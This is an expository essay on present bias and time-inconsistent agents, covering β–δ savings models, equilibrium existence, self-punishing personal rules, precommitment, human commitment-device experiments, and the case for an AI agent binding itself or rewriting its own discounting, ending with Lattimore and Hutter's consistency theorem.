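With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the share consumed is 0.05/0.62, or 8.1%, but each self wants its successors to consume only 5%. Because β reduces the weight of all later periods equally, it doesn't affect how a self compares them. Each self therefore wants its successors to consume 1 − δ, as an exponential discounter with factor δ would. If wealth earns nothing, 43% of it remains after ten periods in equilibrium, whereas 58% would remain if the first self's successors had followed its wishes.

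The formula does not include the share that successors consume, so a naive agent, which wrongly expects them to consume 5%, consumes the same 8.1% as a sophisticated one. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* credits Pollak with this observation about logarithmic satisfaction. It calls the shared plan "effectively consistent" because a single unchanging set of preferences would also produce it, in this case those of an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.919. Ekeland and Lazrak find that the coincidence disappears with other forms of satisfaction.

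Foresight doesn't help the work-and-play agent either, as long as its later selves ignore what earlier ones did. Whatever the later selves do, play adds 0.5 today and work adds 0.3. The sophisticated agent therefore plays every day and gets 1.00, as the naive agent does, and differs only in expecting to play every day.

The savers in the β–δ model have a common interest that the equilibrium does not serve. If all of them had to consume the same share s, a self with one unit of wealth would value the arrangement, leaving out a constant for the return on savings, at

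[1 + βδ/(1 − δ)] ln s + [βδ/(1 − δ)²] ln(1 − s),

which is highest when s is about 5.2%. Every self would rather have everyone consume 5.2% than 8.1%. But if the others do consume 5.2%, each self still does best by consuming 8.1%. The selves are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the next section considers what an agent would pay to escape it.

### Whether an equilibrium exists, and which one

Planning around later selves makes sense only if the selves' plans can be consistent with each other. The usual requirement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no self would gain by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, rewards are bounded, and the distant future adds almost nothing to the value of any policy. The result holds however the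 agent's discount function changes with age, and even if chance affects the results of its actions.

Their proof cuts the problem off after a number of steps, with no rewards beyond that point. The last self then has a simple choice, the self before it can predict that choice, and so on back to the first. This produces a policy for each cut-off. As the cut-off moves later, some of these policies converge to a limit policy, matching it on more and more of the early steps. No self can gain by departing from the limit policy, because any gain would have to come from rewards so remote that they hardly count.

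Savings problems do not meet the first condition, since an agent can consume any amount. Ekeland and Lazrak warn that savings games played in separate periods typically have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leaving the next self slightly more wealth can make its spending jump, and the present self may then have no best choice. The logarithmic model is an exception that does have an equilibrium.

Having more than one equilibrium is also a problem. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which cares only about the present step and the next, waits for ever if it is naive. It can collect only once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. A sophisticated agent cannot wait for ever, because a self that expects the next one to wait would gain nothing it cares about by waiting, and so collects. If it expects the next one to collect, it waits for the larger reward.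 Waiting and collecting must therefore alternate, which leaves exactly two equilibria. Either the selves at odd steps collect and the agent gets 1/2 immediately, or the selves at even steps collect and it gets 2/3 at the second step.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can select the better equilibrium by waiting, because it moves first. But the second self could reason the same way, since it gets 3/4 instead of 2/3 if it also waits and the third self collects. If every self may switch to the equilibrium it likes best, the agent again waits forever. Something outside the theory has to make all the selves expect the same equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter were surprised by how little this question had been studied, and they saw it as another reason to give an agent time-consistent discounting.

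Ekeland and Lazrak met a similar difficulty in a model of growth where each additional unit of capital earns less than the one before. An exponential discounter accumulates capital until the return on one more unit equals its discount rate, so its long-run wealth is determined. For other discount functions, their condition allows a range of outcomes. For example, if an agent discounts at 5% a year and ignores everything more than 20 years away, any long-run return above 5% and up to 10% satisfies the condition. Ekeland and Lazrak could find no further condition to narrow the range, which suggests, but does not prove, that there are many equilibria. If the discount function lies between two exponentials, however, the long-run return lies between their two rates, so the range is narrow for an agent that is only slightly inconsistent.

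The algorithm in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem of choice for one class of agents. It starts with a guess about how all the selves will act, computes what each self would do if its successors followed that guess, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. The usual proof that this method works relies on each round improving the policy, as it does for a time-consistent agent. An inconsistent agent may do worse after a round, because each self responds to successors whose behavior is about to change. Huang and colleagues prove that the guesses still converge to an equilibrium, and that the error shrinks exponentially.

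The result covers agents that act continuously and get a small bonus for randomising their actions. Under these conditions, the equation that defines the equilibrium has only one smooth solution, so the selves don't have to choose among several. The proof also assumes that actions affect the average direction in which the state moves but not how much it fluctuates. One of the test problems is how fast to draw down a retirement account when lifespan is uncertain.

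### Personal rules as threats

The algorithm considers only policies that depend on the date and the current situation. If later selves can also respond to what earlier ones did, the work-and-play agent can do much better than 1.00.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has long argued that people control themselves in this way. In *Breakdown of will*, Ainslie (2001) describes a person as a population of competing interests that bargain over time, with each choice setting a precedent for later ones. Someone who has resolved not to drink on weekdays risks more than one evening by accepting a glass on Tuesday, because they will then find it harder to believe that they will refuse on Wednesday. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie (2012) calls this bundling choices into mutually dependent sets.

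Bundling a choice with later ones like it can reverse a hyperbolic discounter's preference. The agent in the first section, which weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t), took 16 on Tuesday over 30 on Wednesday because 30/2 is only 15. Suppose it will face the same choice a week later and expects to choose then as it does now. Taking the smaller reward both times is worth 16 + 16/8 = 18, and waiting both times is worth 15 + 30/9 = 18.3, so it waits. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, Ainslie attributes this to hyperbolic curves staying relatively high at long delays, which raises the stakes of cooperation. An exponential discounter ranks the options the same way each time, so bundling identical choices never changes its preference.

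A fully sophisticated agent knows its later preferences, so it learns nothing new about them from a lapse. But a lapse can change what each self expects the next one to do. Game theorists call a policy that uses this effect a trigger strategy, under which players cooperate until someone defects and then stop. For the work-and-play agent, the rule could be to work every day, but if any self plays, every later self plays too. Keeping the rule is worth 3.00 to today's self, while breaking it is worth 1.00, of which 0.5 comes from today's play and 0.5 from all the play that follows. The threat is credible because a self that expects all its successors to play does best by playing. The rule is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though nothing prevents any self from playing.

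The savers can use a similar rule, under which each consumes 5.2% until one lapses, and everyone consumes 8.1% after that. A self that breaks the rule does best by consuming 8.1% now, but this returns it to the equilibrium it likes less.

Present bias limits what such threats can achieve, because the punishment always lies in the discounted future. *Repeated games with present biased preferences* (2007) examines games between several β–δ players. Exponential players with a lower discount factor could sustain any payoffs that these players can. Making players more patient by raising β or δ can remove some of the sustainable payoffs, unless the worst outcome that players can force on one another is already an equilibrium of a single round.

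### Whether later selves would forgive a lapse

The threat to play for ever after a lapse works only if a later self would carry it out. Suppose that the work-and-play agent lapses on Monday. On Tuesday, it faces the same future as it did on Monday, and the rule requires it to play for ever, which is worth 1.00. Returning to work immediately is worth 3.00, and playing once more before returning is worth 3.20, so the agent has reason to forgive Monday's lapse. If it will, the Monday self can play, leave the work to its successors and get 3.20 instead of 3.00. Strotz quotes the familiar resolution that "the next one is the last one", and an agent that always forgives can make this resolution every day.

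The punishment need not last for ever. If the selves return to work after a fixed number of further days of play, a lapse is worth the following to the self that commits it:

| Further days of play after a lapse | Value of lapsing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 2.91 |
| Without end | 1.00 |

Three days of punishment are enough to make a lapse worth less than the 3.00 from steady work. The self on the first of those days would still rather end the punishment early and have work resume the next day. A shorter punishment reduces the temptation to forgive but does not remove it.

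Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, treats a person who reconsiders a plan and a group that renegotiates an agreement as instances of one problem, and argues that consistent planning needs a stricter standard than subgame perfection. Narayana Kocherlakota had proposed one in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996). Under this standard, an equilibrium must have the same value after every history to the self that then has to act, and no other equilibrium with this property may have a higher value. If one history led to a worse future than another, the self in the worse position could act as if the better history had occurred, because its options are the same after either history.

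This standard at first seems to confirm the objection when applied to the work-and-play agent. Permanent play is the only deterministic rule that meets it. Rules that mix days of work and days of play fail because their value changes from day to day. Permanent work is worth 3.00 every day, but a rule that returned to it after every lapse would not punish lapses, so the agent would gain by lapsing.

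The agent can escape this result by rolling a die. Suppose it works every day until one of its selves lapses. On each morning after a lapse, it returns to permanent work with a probability of one third, and otherwise plays that day and rolls again the next morning. Before the roll, the future is worth 0.5 to the play subagent and 2.5 to the work subagent, for a total of 3.00. The total is also 3.00 after the roll, whatever the outcome. Permanent work is worth 3.00 too, so no self has a reason to ignore the lapse and return directly to work.

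The punishment still deters, because it looks worse from a day earlier. To the self considering a lapse, the play subagent's 0.5 shrinks to 0.25 and the work subagent's 2.5 to 2.25, for a total of 2.50, compared with 2.70 for permanent work from tomorrow. The lapse therefore lowers the value of the future by 0.20, exactly what the self gains by playing instead of working today. The same disagreement between selves that caused the problem makes it possible to punish one self without hurting the next.

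However, the deterrence has no margin, because the working self is exactly indifferent between keeping the rule and breaking it. The punished selves would have a reason to forgive if the chance of returning to work were lower, and today's self would have a reason to lapse if it were higher. The agent must also keep a reliable record of its past choices, and its selves must all accept the same die.

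Kocherlakota's standard is harder to apply to saving, where a self that inherits less is worse off under any rule. The title of one later paper, *On nonexistence of reconsideration-proof equilibrium with state variables*, refers to problems of this kind, in which earlier choices change what is available later. *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) provides a method for finding these equilibria when satisfaction can be separated by period in a suitable way. The method covers four of Kocherlakota's five examples.

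## The case that the agent binds its later selves

The rules in the last section hold only while every self expects the others to keep them. Precommitment doesn't depend on that expectation, because the later selves must carry out the plan even if they would prefer not to. The work-and-play agent would bind itself to play today and work from tomorrow on. That plan is worth 3.20 to today's self, compared with 1.00 if its later selves ignore the past and 3.00 if they all keep a rule against playing.

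Strotz thought that precommitment was always the preferred strategy for an agent that faces no uncertainty. If binding is free, the agent can't do worse by binding, because it could bind itself to the plan its later selves would have followed anyway, and it will usually do better. Binding also leaves its later selves' preferences unchanged and lets them decide everything the restriction doesn't cover, which is an advantage for an agent that can't predict how a change to its discounting would affect its other decisions.

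Strotz found many examples of precommitment in ordinary life. People joined Christmas Clubs, which were savings schemes with low returns, and he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He called joining the army "perhaps the supreme device open to most people". He expected people to regret such steps later, since a later self that never wanted to deviate would not have needed binding. The US Army also gave volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suited people who wanted discipline, but not yet. The work-and-play agent's plan also imposes discipline later rather than immediately.

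Binding can also favour the present. Strotz pointed out that buying on credit is often a precommitment that makes later selves pay for a present pleasure.

### What commitment is worth

In the logarithmic savings model with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, each self consumes 8.1% of its wealth but wants its successors to consume 5% of theirs. Suppose today's self can pay to hold all its successors to 5% while leaving its own consumption unrestricted. The most it would pay can be calculated in four steps.

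1. If today's self leaves wealth K and every successor consumes a share s, consumption t periods from now is s(1 − s)^(t−1)K. (Returns on savings add a constant to the value of every plan, so they drop out.)
2. Taking logarithms, weighting each period by βδ^t and adding up, the part of the total that depends on s is β[δ/(1 − δ)] ln s + β[δ²/(1 − δ)²] ln(1 − s), or 11.4 ln s + 216.6 ln(1 − s). This is −46.91 when s is 8.1% and −45.26 when s is 5%, so binding the successors adds 1.65.
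3. Consumption at every date is proportional to today's wealth W, so W contributes [1 + βδ/(1 − δ)] ln W = 12.4 ln W. Today's self consumes 8.1% of whatever it has in either case, so nothing else changes.
4. Giving up a fraction p of its wealth therefore costs today's self −12.4 ln(1 − p). This equals 1.65 when p = 1 − e^(−1.65/12.4), which is about 12.5%.

That is roughly what the agent consumes in a period and a half. The price depends heavily on how present-biased the agent is:

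| β | Share each self consumes | Wealth that today's self would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.7 | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.6 | 8.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 22.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from binding the later selves. With β = 0.6, today's self would still give up 11.7% of its wealth for an arrangement that held it to 5% as well. For a later self that is bound along with all its successors, a single exemption is worth just under 1% of its wealth. A fine of 1% of wealth for each lapse would therefore hold it to the plan, provided that its successors stay bound and somebody collects the fine.

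Precommitment is valuable mainly to an agent whose selves cannot otherwise cooperate. The calculation assumes that without commitment, each self would consume 8.1%. If the selves could already sustain the cooperative rule from the last section, under which each consumes 5.2%, binding would be worth less than 1% of wealth to today's self.

Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, made a similar calculation for consumers who care more about steady consumption. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, he found that a consumer would pay nine tenths of a year's income for a policy that held every self, including the present one, to the saving rate the present self wants for its successors. Income in his model is the 4% return on wealth, so this comes to about 3.7% of wealth. He chose β to match a survey in which Americans reported saving about ten percentage points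 less of their income than they thought they should.

### Illiquid assets and advance notice

Many people can limit their later spending by putting money where they cannot reach it quickly, though few can sign a contract that fixes their spending for life. Laibson models this with two assets that earn the same return. A consumer can spend the liquid asset immediately, but must start selling the illiquid one a period before receiving the money. He compares illiquid assets to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they pay well over time but lose much of their value if the owner tries to cash them in at once. By his count, more than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid, mostly pensions, homes, land, businesses and durable goods.

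The delay works because a self that decides how much to release for next period is choosing between next period and later ones, and β plays no part in that choice. The protection is only partial, because a self can lock up its savings but, in this model, can't stop the next self from spending all of its wages.

In Laibson's model, a consumer with β = 0.6 would need a one-off payment of 9% of a year's output to accept a world where people can borrow instantly against illiquid assets. With β = 0.8, the payment falls to 1.6%. For very low values of β, the consumer would welcome the change, because the chance to spend almost everything now outweighs the loss of control over later selves.

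Laibson's 1996 paper extends the idea by having each self choose the next period's consumption instead of its own. Although each self binds only the next one, over a long horizon the selves settle on the share that each wants its successors to consume, which is 5% in the example above.

The same device solves the work-and-play agent's problem completely. Suppose each self can choose only tomorrow's action, which goes into a queue that the later self can't alter. Every self prefers work to play for tomorrow (0.27 against 0.25), so it queues work. If the agent plays on the first day, before the queue takes effect, it gets the full 3.20. One day's notice is enough here, but if play were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, play tomorrow would look better than work tomorrow (0.30 against 0.27), and the agent would need two days' notice.

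All of these arrangements work only if later selves cannot undo them. Laibson gives the example of someone who hands all their assets to one bank to be paid out as an annuity. A later self can use the annuity as collateral for a loan from a second bank and spend the money. He also argues that contracts that force people to save are fragile because tomorrow's self will want to renegotiate them. American courts will generally not help, because the other party loses nothing when the saver fails to save. Courts award compensation for losses and refuse to enforce penalties meant only to deter a breach.

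Laibson suggests that credit cards weakened commitment in this way. The share of American families with a card that many shops accept rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. In his model with β = 0.6, instant borrowing lowers the economy's stock of capital from 3.0 to 2.7 times annual output. Saving in the United States fell from the mid-1980s, but the timing is weak evidence that credit cards were one of the many causes.

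A government could restore the commitment by taxing lapses. Laibson found in his 1996 paper that a penalty of 1 − β on each dollar of excess spending is enough, because it cancels the extra weight on the present. With β = 0.6, the penalty is 40 cents per dollar. If the government also subsidises the interest rate by 1.5 percentage points, 10 cents is enough. Those terms were close to those of American retirement accounts at the time.

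### Planners, doers and temptation

In the cases so far, the agent binds itself because it would otherwise give in. It may also have reason to bind itself when it could resist but doing so takes effort.

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a model of this kind in 1981. In it, a person has a farsighted planner and a series of doers, each of which wants to consume in its own period. The planner and the current doer exist at the same time, so their conflict is more like one between subagents than one between selves at different dates. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) describes two ways the planner can restrain a doer: it can use willpower, which takes effort and reduces the doer's enjoyment, or it can use a habit or an outside constraint to limit what the doer may spend.

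In the later version of the model, people sort their money into mental accounts for current income, assets and future income. When they allow themselves to spend from an account, a large balance is tempting, so spending less than the full balance takes more willpower. A rule against dipping into savings spares them this effort by putting the whole account off limits. Someone who struggles not to overspend with a credit card may be better off cutting it up, even though they lose a convenient way to pay.

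Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned the cost of resistance into a theory of choice between menus, or sets of options. In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), each option x has a value u(x) to the agent when it can commit and a strength as a temptation v(x). The agent picks the option with the largest u + v, and the menu is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x).

Suppose that fruit has u = 10 and v = 0, and cake has u = 4 and v = 5. From a menu with both, the agent picks fruit, because 10 is more than 4 + 5 = 9. But that menu is worth only 10 − 5 = 5, while a menu with fruit alone is worth 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 5 units of value to remove a cake it would not have eaten.

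This motive cannot arise in Strotz's model, where an option that no later self will choose makes no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, state the difference as a condition on choices. For an agent in Strotz's model, two menus merged into one must be exactly as good as one of the two, because the agent knows which of them its later choice will come from. The example violates this condition because the merged menu is worth 5, between 10 for fruit and 4 for cake.

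The two theories can also describe the same behavior but differ on who benefits. On Strotz's account, when an agent locks up its savings because it would otherwise spend them, today's self gains and tomorrow's self loses. Gul and Pesendorfer instead model the agent as having the same preferences in every period and always being better off without the temptation. They prove that no finite set of observed choices can distinguish Strotz's agent from a suitably chosen agent with costly self-control. The case for binding is stronger on their account because no self objects, but choices alone can't show that the account is correct.

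The work-and-play agent has no such motive. It adds up the values of its options, and having an option to play does not make it worse off on a day when it works. If a software agent can resist a temptation, it would have a reason to remove that temptation only if resisting used up something it values, such as computing time.

### How much binding a planner needs

A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself does reasonably well at some problems and very badly at others. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) represent a task as a network of steps and ask how badly such an agent can do in the worst case. They set δ to 1, which leaves present bias as the only form of discounting. If every step has a cost and the agent must finish, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible total, or about 1.67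 times when β = 0.6. A naive agent's total cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

When the steps bring rewards instead, the comparison reverses. A naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated one may get almost nothing. Suppose that β is 0.6 and the agent can collect only once. The reward is 1 today and grows by 60% a day for ten days, to about 110. Each self values the next day's reward at only 0.96 times the current one (0.6 × 1.6), so the self on day 9 would collect rather than wait. In a sophisticated agent, the self on day 8 foresees this and would collect too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier self, so the agent collects on the first day and gets 1. A naive agent expects to wait for the 110, keeps waiting until day 9 and collects about 69.

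Commitment is most useful in problems like this one, and a small restriction can be enough. If today's self removes the option to collect on day 9, the self on day 8 will compare 43 with 0.6 × 110 = 66 and wait. Every earlier self will wait too, so the reward rises from 1 to 110.

Kleinberg and colleagues analyse this device and two others:

- **Removing options.** In a network with n points and for any k above 2, removing at most a fraction 2/k of the steps is enough to secure at least n^(−k) of the best reward. That can still be tiny, but it shrinks far more slowly than without commitment. With 1,000 points and k = 4, the guarantee is one part in 10¹², whereas rewards that grow by 60% at each point could leave an unbound agent with about one part in 10²⁰⁴.
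- **Adding bypasses.** The agent can add steps that carry no reward but skip over later choices. This secures at least β/n of the best reward. In the example, the first self would go straight to day 10.
- **Paying now to raise later rewards.** Adding about 4.6 to the final 110 would make every self wait. In other networks, however, the agent still gets an exponentially small share of the best reward.

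These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often an agent would meet such problems. They also assume that the agent can see the whole network before it starts.

### An AI that weakens its later self

An AI might bind itself in ways that people rarely can. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI could reduce its future self's intelligence and resources, or restrict or corrupt the information that reaches it. The weakened self would mostly share its predecessor's aims, and would know both what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor could make much better decisions. It might then follow the old plan because it no longer trusts itself to find a better one.

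With this method, the later self can still disobey, which it could not do if the option had been removed. It obeys only if the harm it expects from its own bad decisions outweighs its disagreement with the earlier self about timing. The method should therefore work best when present bias is mild, which is also when commitment is least useful.

Miller and Yampolskiy recognise that the method fails if the future self could face too many situations for its predecessor to give instructions for each. The weakened self must then make its own decisions with less ability and worse information. Lower intelligence also makes the agent worse at all its other tasks, which removing the option to collect on day 9 would not do. An agent that can use a queue or remove particular options would have little reason to choose this method.

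### Do people want commitment?

If precommitment is valuable, people who know they are present-biased should want it, and some do. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a new savings account. The account paid no extra interest, and clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The offer was accepted by 202 clients (28.4%). Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to accept.

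After a year, the people offered the account had increased their savings by 81% relative to a control group. This average includes the majority who declined, so the effect on those who accepted was probably much larger. Some may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives as well as from themselves. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, does not count such advantages within the household as pure commitment.

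People who want commitment may prefer strict forms of it. In *Self Control and Commitment*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues had participants divide money between an account with free withdrawals and one with restrictions that varied at random. When both accounts paid the same interest, the strictest version of the restricted account attracted more money than any other version.

In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch compared two classes in an executive course. One class had evenly spaced deadlines for three papers, while students in the other set their own binding deadlines, with a grade penalty for lateness. These students could have set every deadline for the last day and still handed in work early, but most chose earlier dates. They got lower grades than the class with evenly spaced deadlines. In a second study, the researchers paid people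 to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single final deadline. People were therefore willing to bind themselves and benefited from doing so, but they did not choose the most effective deadlines.

Outside experiments, pure commitment is rare. Laibson (2015) observes that few commitment products have reached the market without the involvement of behavioral economists or their students. Even in experiments, usually only a minority accept commitment, and people seldom pay much for it. Laibson argues that present-biased people often have good reason to refuse commitment.

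His main example is a one-off task that takes about an hour. Its cost varies randomly from $0 to $40 each day, and every day of delay costs another $5. A sophisticated person with β = 0.7 will do the task on the first day that it costs less than about $14.70. The expected total, including delay, is about $16. A binding deadline on the first day would cost $20 on average, because the person could no longer wait for a convenient day. Without present bias, the expected total would be $15, so procrastination costs this person only about $1.

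Commitment is worthwhile in this model if the cost of the task varies less from day to day, but a $5 charge for setting up the contract eliminates nearly all of these cases. Partial naivety further reduces demand for commitment. Someone whose β is 0.7 but who believes it is 0.85 expects to procrastinate less than they will, so they see less reason to bind themselves.

Having to give up some utility to set up the binding also gives an agent a reason to postpone it. Suppose binding reduces the utility of the work-and-play agent's play subagent by 0.1 on the day it happens. Binding today is worth 3.20 − 0.10 = 3.10 to the whole agent. If tomorrow's self will do the binding, the agent can play twice and then work, which is worth 3.18 − 0.05 = 3.13, so it prefers to wait a day. A sophisticated agent would not wait two days, because that would lower the value to 3.04, but an agent that always wrongly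 expects to bind itself tomorrow would never bind itself.

A weak commitment can also leave a partly naive agent worse off than no commitment, because the agent deviates anyway and pays the penalty. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments and let them choose both the savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of those who took the account defaulted and paid the penalty. John argues that many had chosen penalties too small to change their behavior. People whose answers suggested they understood their present bias were less likely to take the account and less likely to default.

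Carrera and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They let gym members choose between receiving money unconditionally and receiving the same amount only if they visited the gym often enough. Many chose the conditional contract, and they exercised more. But about half of those who accepted a contract to visit more also accepted one to visit less, and hardly anyone can have wanted both. Take-up was only weakly related to measured present bias or to awareness of it. Information that made people more aware of their inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, although the theory of sophisticated agents predicts an increase.

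These results weaken the human evidence on both sides. Some people who accept commitment are confused about what they are agreeing to, so take-up does not measure how many people understand their present bias. But refusal doesn't show that commitment is worthless, since some people underestimate their bias and others face drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

### Which of these limits apply to software

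Several of the obstacles humans face are much smaller for a software agent. It may be able to remove an action from its own list of options with almost no effort, and without a contract, a bank or a court. If it has access to its own decision procedure, it can run it on tomorrow's choice to see what it will do, so partial naivety is less likely. It can also calculate whether a penalty is large enough, which most of John's savers apparently failed to do. An agent that can simulate the consequences of a contract's terms is less likely to be confused about them, though language models that give different answers to equivalent questions may be just as confused as the gym members.

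The random costs in Laibson's example would affect software just as much, because making a deadline easy to set and enforceable does not make it more flexible.

Software's later self may also be better able to undo a commitment than a person's. A saver who has locked up money for a year usually cannot change the bank's rules, but an agent that can edit its own list of options today can presumably do so again tomorrow, when its later self will want to. To bind itself, the agent must give up that ability or hand control to something that the later self can't persuade, deceive or replace. It must also close off indirect routes like Laibson's second bank, which for software might include asking another program to perform the forbidden action.

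## The case that the agent rewrites its own discounting

A self bound by precommitment keeps looking for a way out because it still wants what the restriction denies it. If today's self can instead change how tomorrow's self weighs the future, that motive disappears, and tomorrow's self will follow the plan because it prefers the plan. Nobody has to keep its options restricted, fine it for deviating or close loopholes.

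Strotz drew a similar distinction among people. He supposed that most people are born present-biased and that parents and society teach them consistency. This training changes some people's tastes, so precommitment no longer attracts them. Others only learn to behave consistently, and their original discount function still shows at times in "splurges, binges, and extravagances". An agent that could edit its own discounting could make itself like the first group.

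A rewrite also covers choices that today's self did not foresee, because the new weights apply to whatever options turn up, whereas a restriction must specify what it forbids. In the last section's example of a task that is harder on some days than others, a binding deadline did more harm than procrastination because it ruled out waiting for an easier day. An agent that removed its present bias beforehand could still wait but would not procrastinate.

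Miller and Yampolskiy base their case on the idea that a present-biased agent's later selves are, in a sense, other agents. An agent can gain by changing its own preferences if the change improves how other agents behave. For example, an AGI that is open to blackmail might give itself an intrinsic dislike of giving in, and let potential blackmailers see the change. A present-biased agent can likewise change its preferences to improve how its later selves behave.

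They add that such an agent cannot be content with its later selves' choices, because an agent that preferred its future preferences would already have them. This shows that today's self would like its successors to choose differently, but not that a rewrite is worth its drawbacks and risks, which the next section considers. The argument also does not depend on inconsistency being irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy use the economists' definition, under which an agent is rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it acts on them. A present-biased agent can meet that standard every day. Its only reason to rewrite itself is that it expects to get more of what it wants today.

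### A worked example

In Miller and Yampolskiy's example from the first section, on Monday the agent wants to wait for Wednesday's 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. In their version of the rewrite, the agent changes its discounting on Monday, replacing the weight 1/(1+t) for a reward t days away with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite.

| When the agent judges | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
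|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | Wait |
| Tuesday, without the rewrite | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 | Take the 16 |
| Tuesday, after the rewrite (m = 1) | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | Wait |

Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so their sum stays the same. A reward due n days after the rewrite has the weight 1/(1+n) no matter when the agent considers it. The new discount function therefore gives each date a fixed weight, and to use it the agent needs only a record of when it made the rewrite and a reliable clock.

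On Monday, the agent values what it expects to get at 8 without the rewrite and 10 with it, so it would give up anything it values at less than 2 to make the rewrite. Binding Tuesday's self to wait would be worth just as much in this one choice, but the rewrite also settles every later choice the way Monday's self would like.

The example works only for rewards that the agent cannot borrow against. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that can borrow and lend at an interest rate i will discount money exponentially, with a factor of 1/(1+i). If the rewards were money and the interest rate were 10% a day, Tuesday's self could choose the 30, borrow 27 against it and immediately have more to spend than if it had taken the 16. The case for a rewrite therefore applies to things like effort, consumption or progress towards a goal, when there is no market for borrowing against them.

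### Why the result is rarely exponential

A present-biased agent that can modify itself need not become an exponential discounter, though it is often claimed that it would because no other kind of discounting is consistent. Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind among discount functions that depend on delay alone, and after the rewrite the agent's discounting no longer depends on delay alone.

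The terminology is also confusing, because Rasmusen calls any discounting by calendar date "exponential", whatever its shape. One of his examples attaches the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+0.1t) to fixed years. The resulting schedule is consistent, and its annual discount rate falls from 10% to 7% over six years. By his definition the common claim is true, but the agent it describes has no constant discount factor.

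Switching to exponential discounting, with a constant discount factor, would not give the agent's current self what it wants. Suppose Miller and Yampolskiy's agent can have 7 on Tuesday or 10 on Wednesday, and later has a separate choice between 7 on Wednesday and 10 on Thursday. Monday's self weights rewards on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It wants Tuesday's self to take the 7 (3.50 against 3.33) and Wednesday's self to wait for the 10 (2.50 against 2.33). An exponential discounter would either take the 7 both times or wait both times.

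An agent that switches to exponential discounting would also have to pick a constant discount rate. Strotz considered whether people should learn to replace their true discount function with an exponential one. He asked why the constant should match the true function's slope at the present moment, but left the question open. An agent that attaches its current weights to dates doesn't have to make this choice.

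### The characterisation theorem

Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which ways of discounting are consistent when an agent may use different weights at each step. Write d₁(s) for the weight that the first self gives to a reward on date s, and dₖ(s) for the weight that the self at step k gives to it. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

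dₖ(s) = αₖ d₁(s) for every date s from k onwards.

Each later self must therefore use the first self's weights, apart from a common positive factor. This is enough for consistency, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

For an agent's selves never to disagree, their weights on future dates must differ only by a constant multiple. If an agent can have 2 on Tuesday or 3 on Wednesday, and Monday's self weights those days by 1/2 and 1/3, each option is worth 1 to Monday's self and it is indifferent. Tuesday's self must be indifferent too. If it strictly preferred the 2, it would still prefer it after a very slight reduction, but Monday's self would then prefer the 3. If it strictly preferred the 3, slightly reducing the 3 would produce the opposite disagreement. So both selves must weight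 the two days in the same ratio. Lattimore and Hutter apply this argument to one pair of dates after another, and because neighbouring pairs share a date, the same multiple must hold for all of them.

Strotz's result about exponential discounting follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose that weights depend only on delay. The second self then gives date s + 1 the weight that the first self gives date s, so d₂(s+1) = d₁(s).
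2. If the agent is also consistent, the theorem requires that d₂(s+1) = α₂ d₁(s+1).
3. Combining the two gives d₁(s+1) = d₁(s)/α₂. Each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α₂.

Strotz's own proof treats time as continuous. He required that the condition for the best consumption plan be the same whenever the agent reconsiders. This holds only if the logarithm of the discount function falls at a constant rate.

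Without the assumption in step 1, there are many consistent ways to discount. Lattimore and Hutter show that each can be constructed by choosing any weights for the first self and having every later self use the same weights for the same dates. A consistent rewrite must therefore produce a dated schedule. For today's self to also agree with everything its successors do, the schedule must use the weights that today's self already has.

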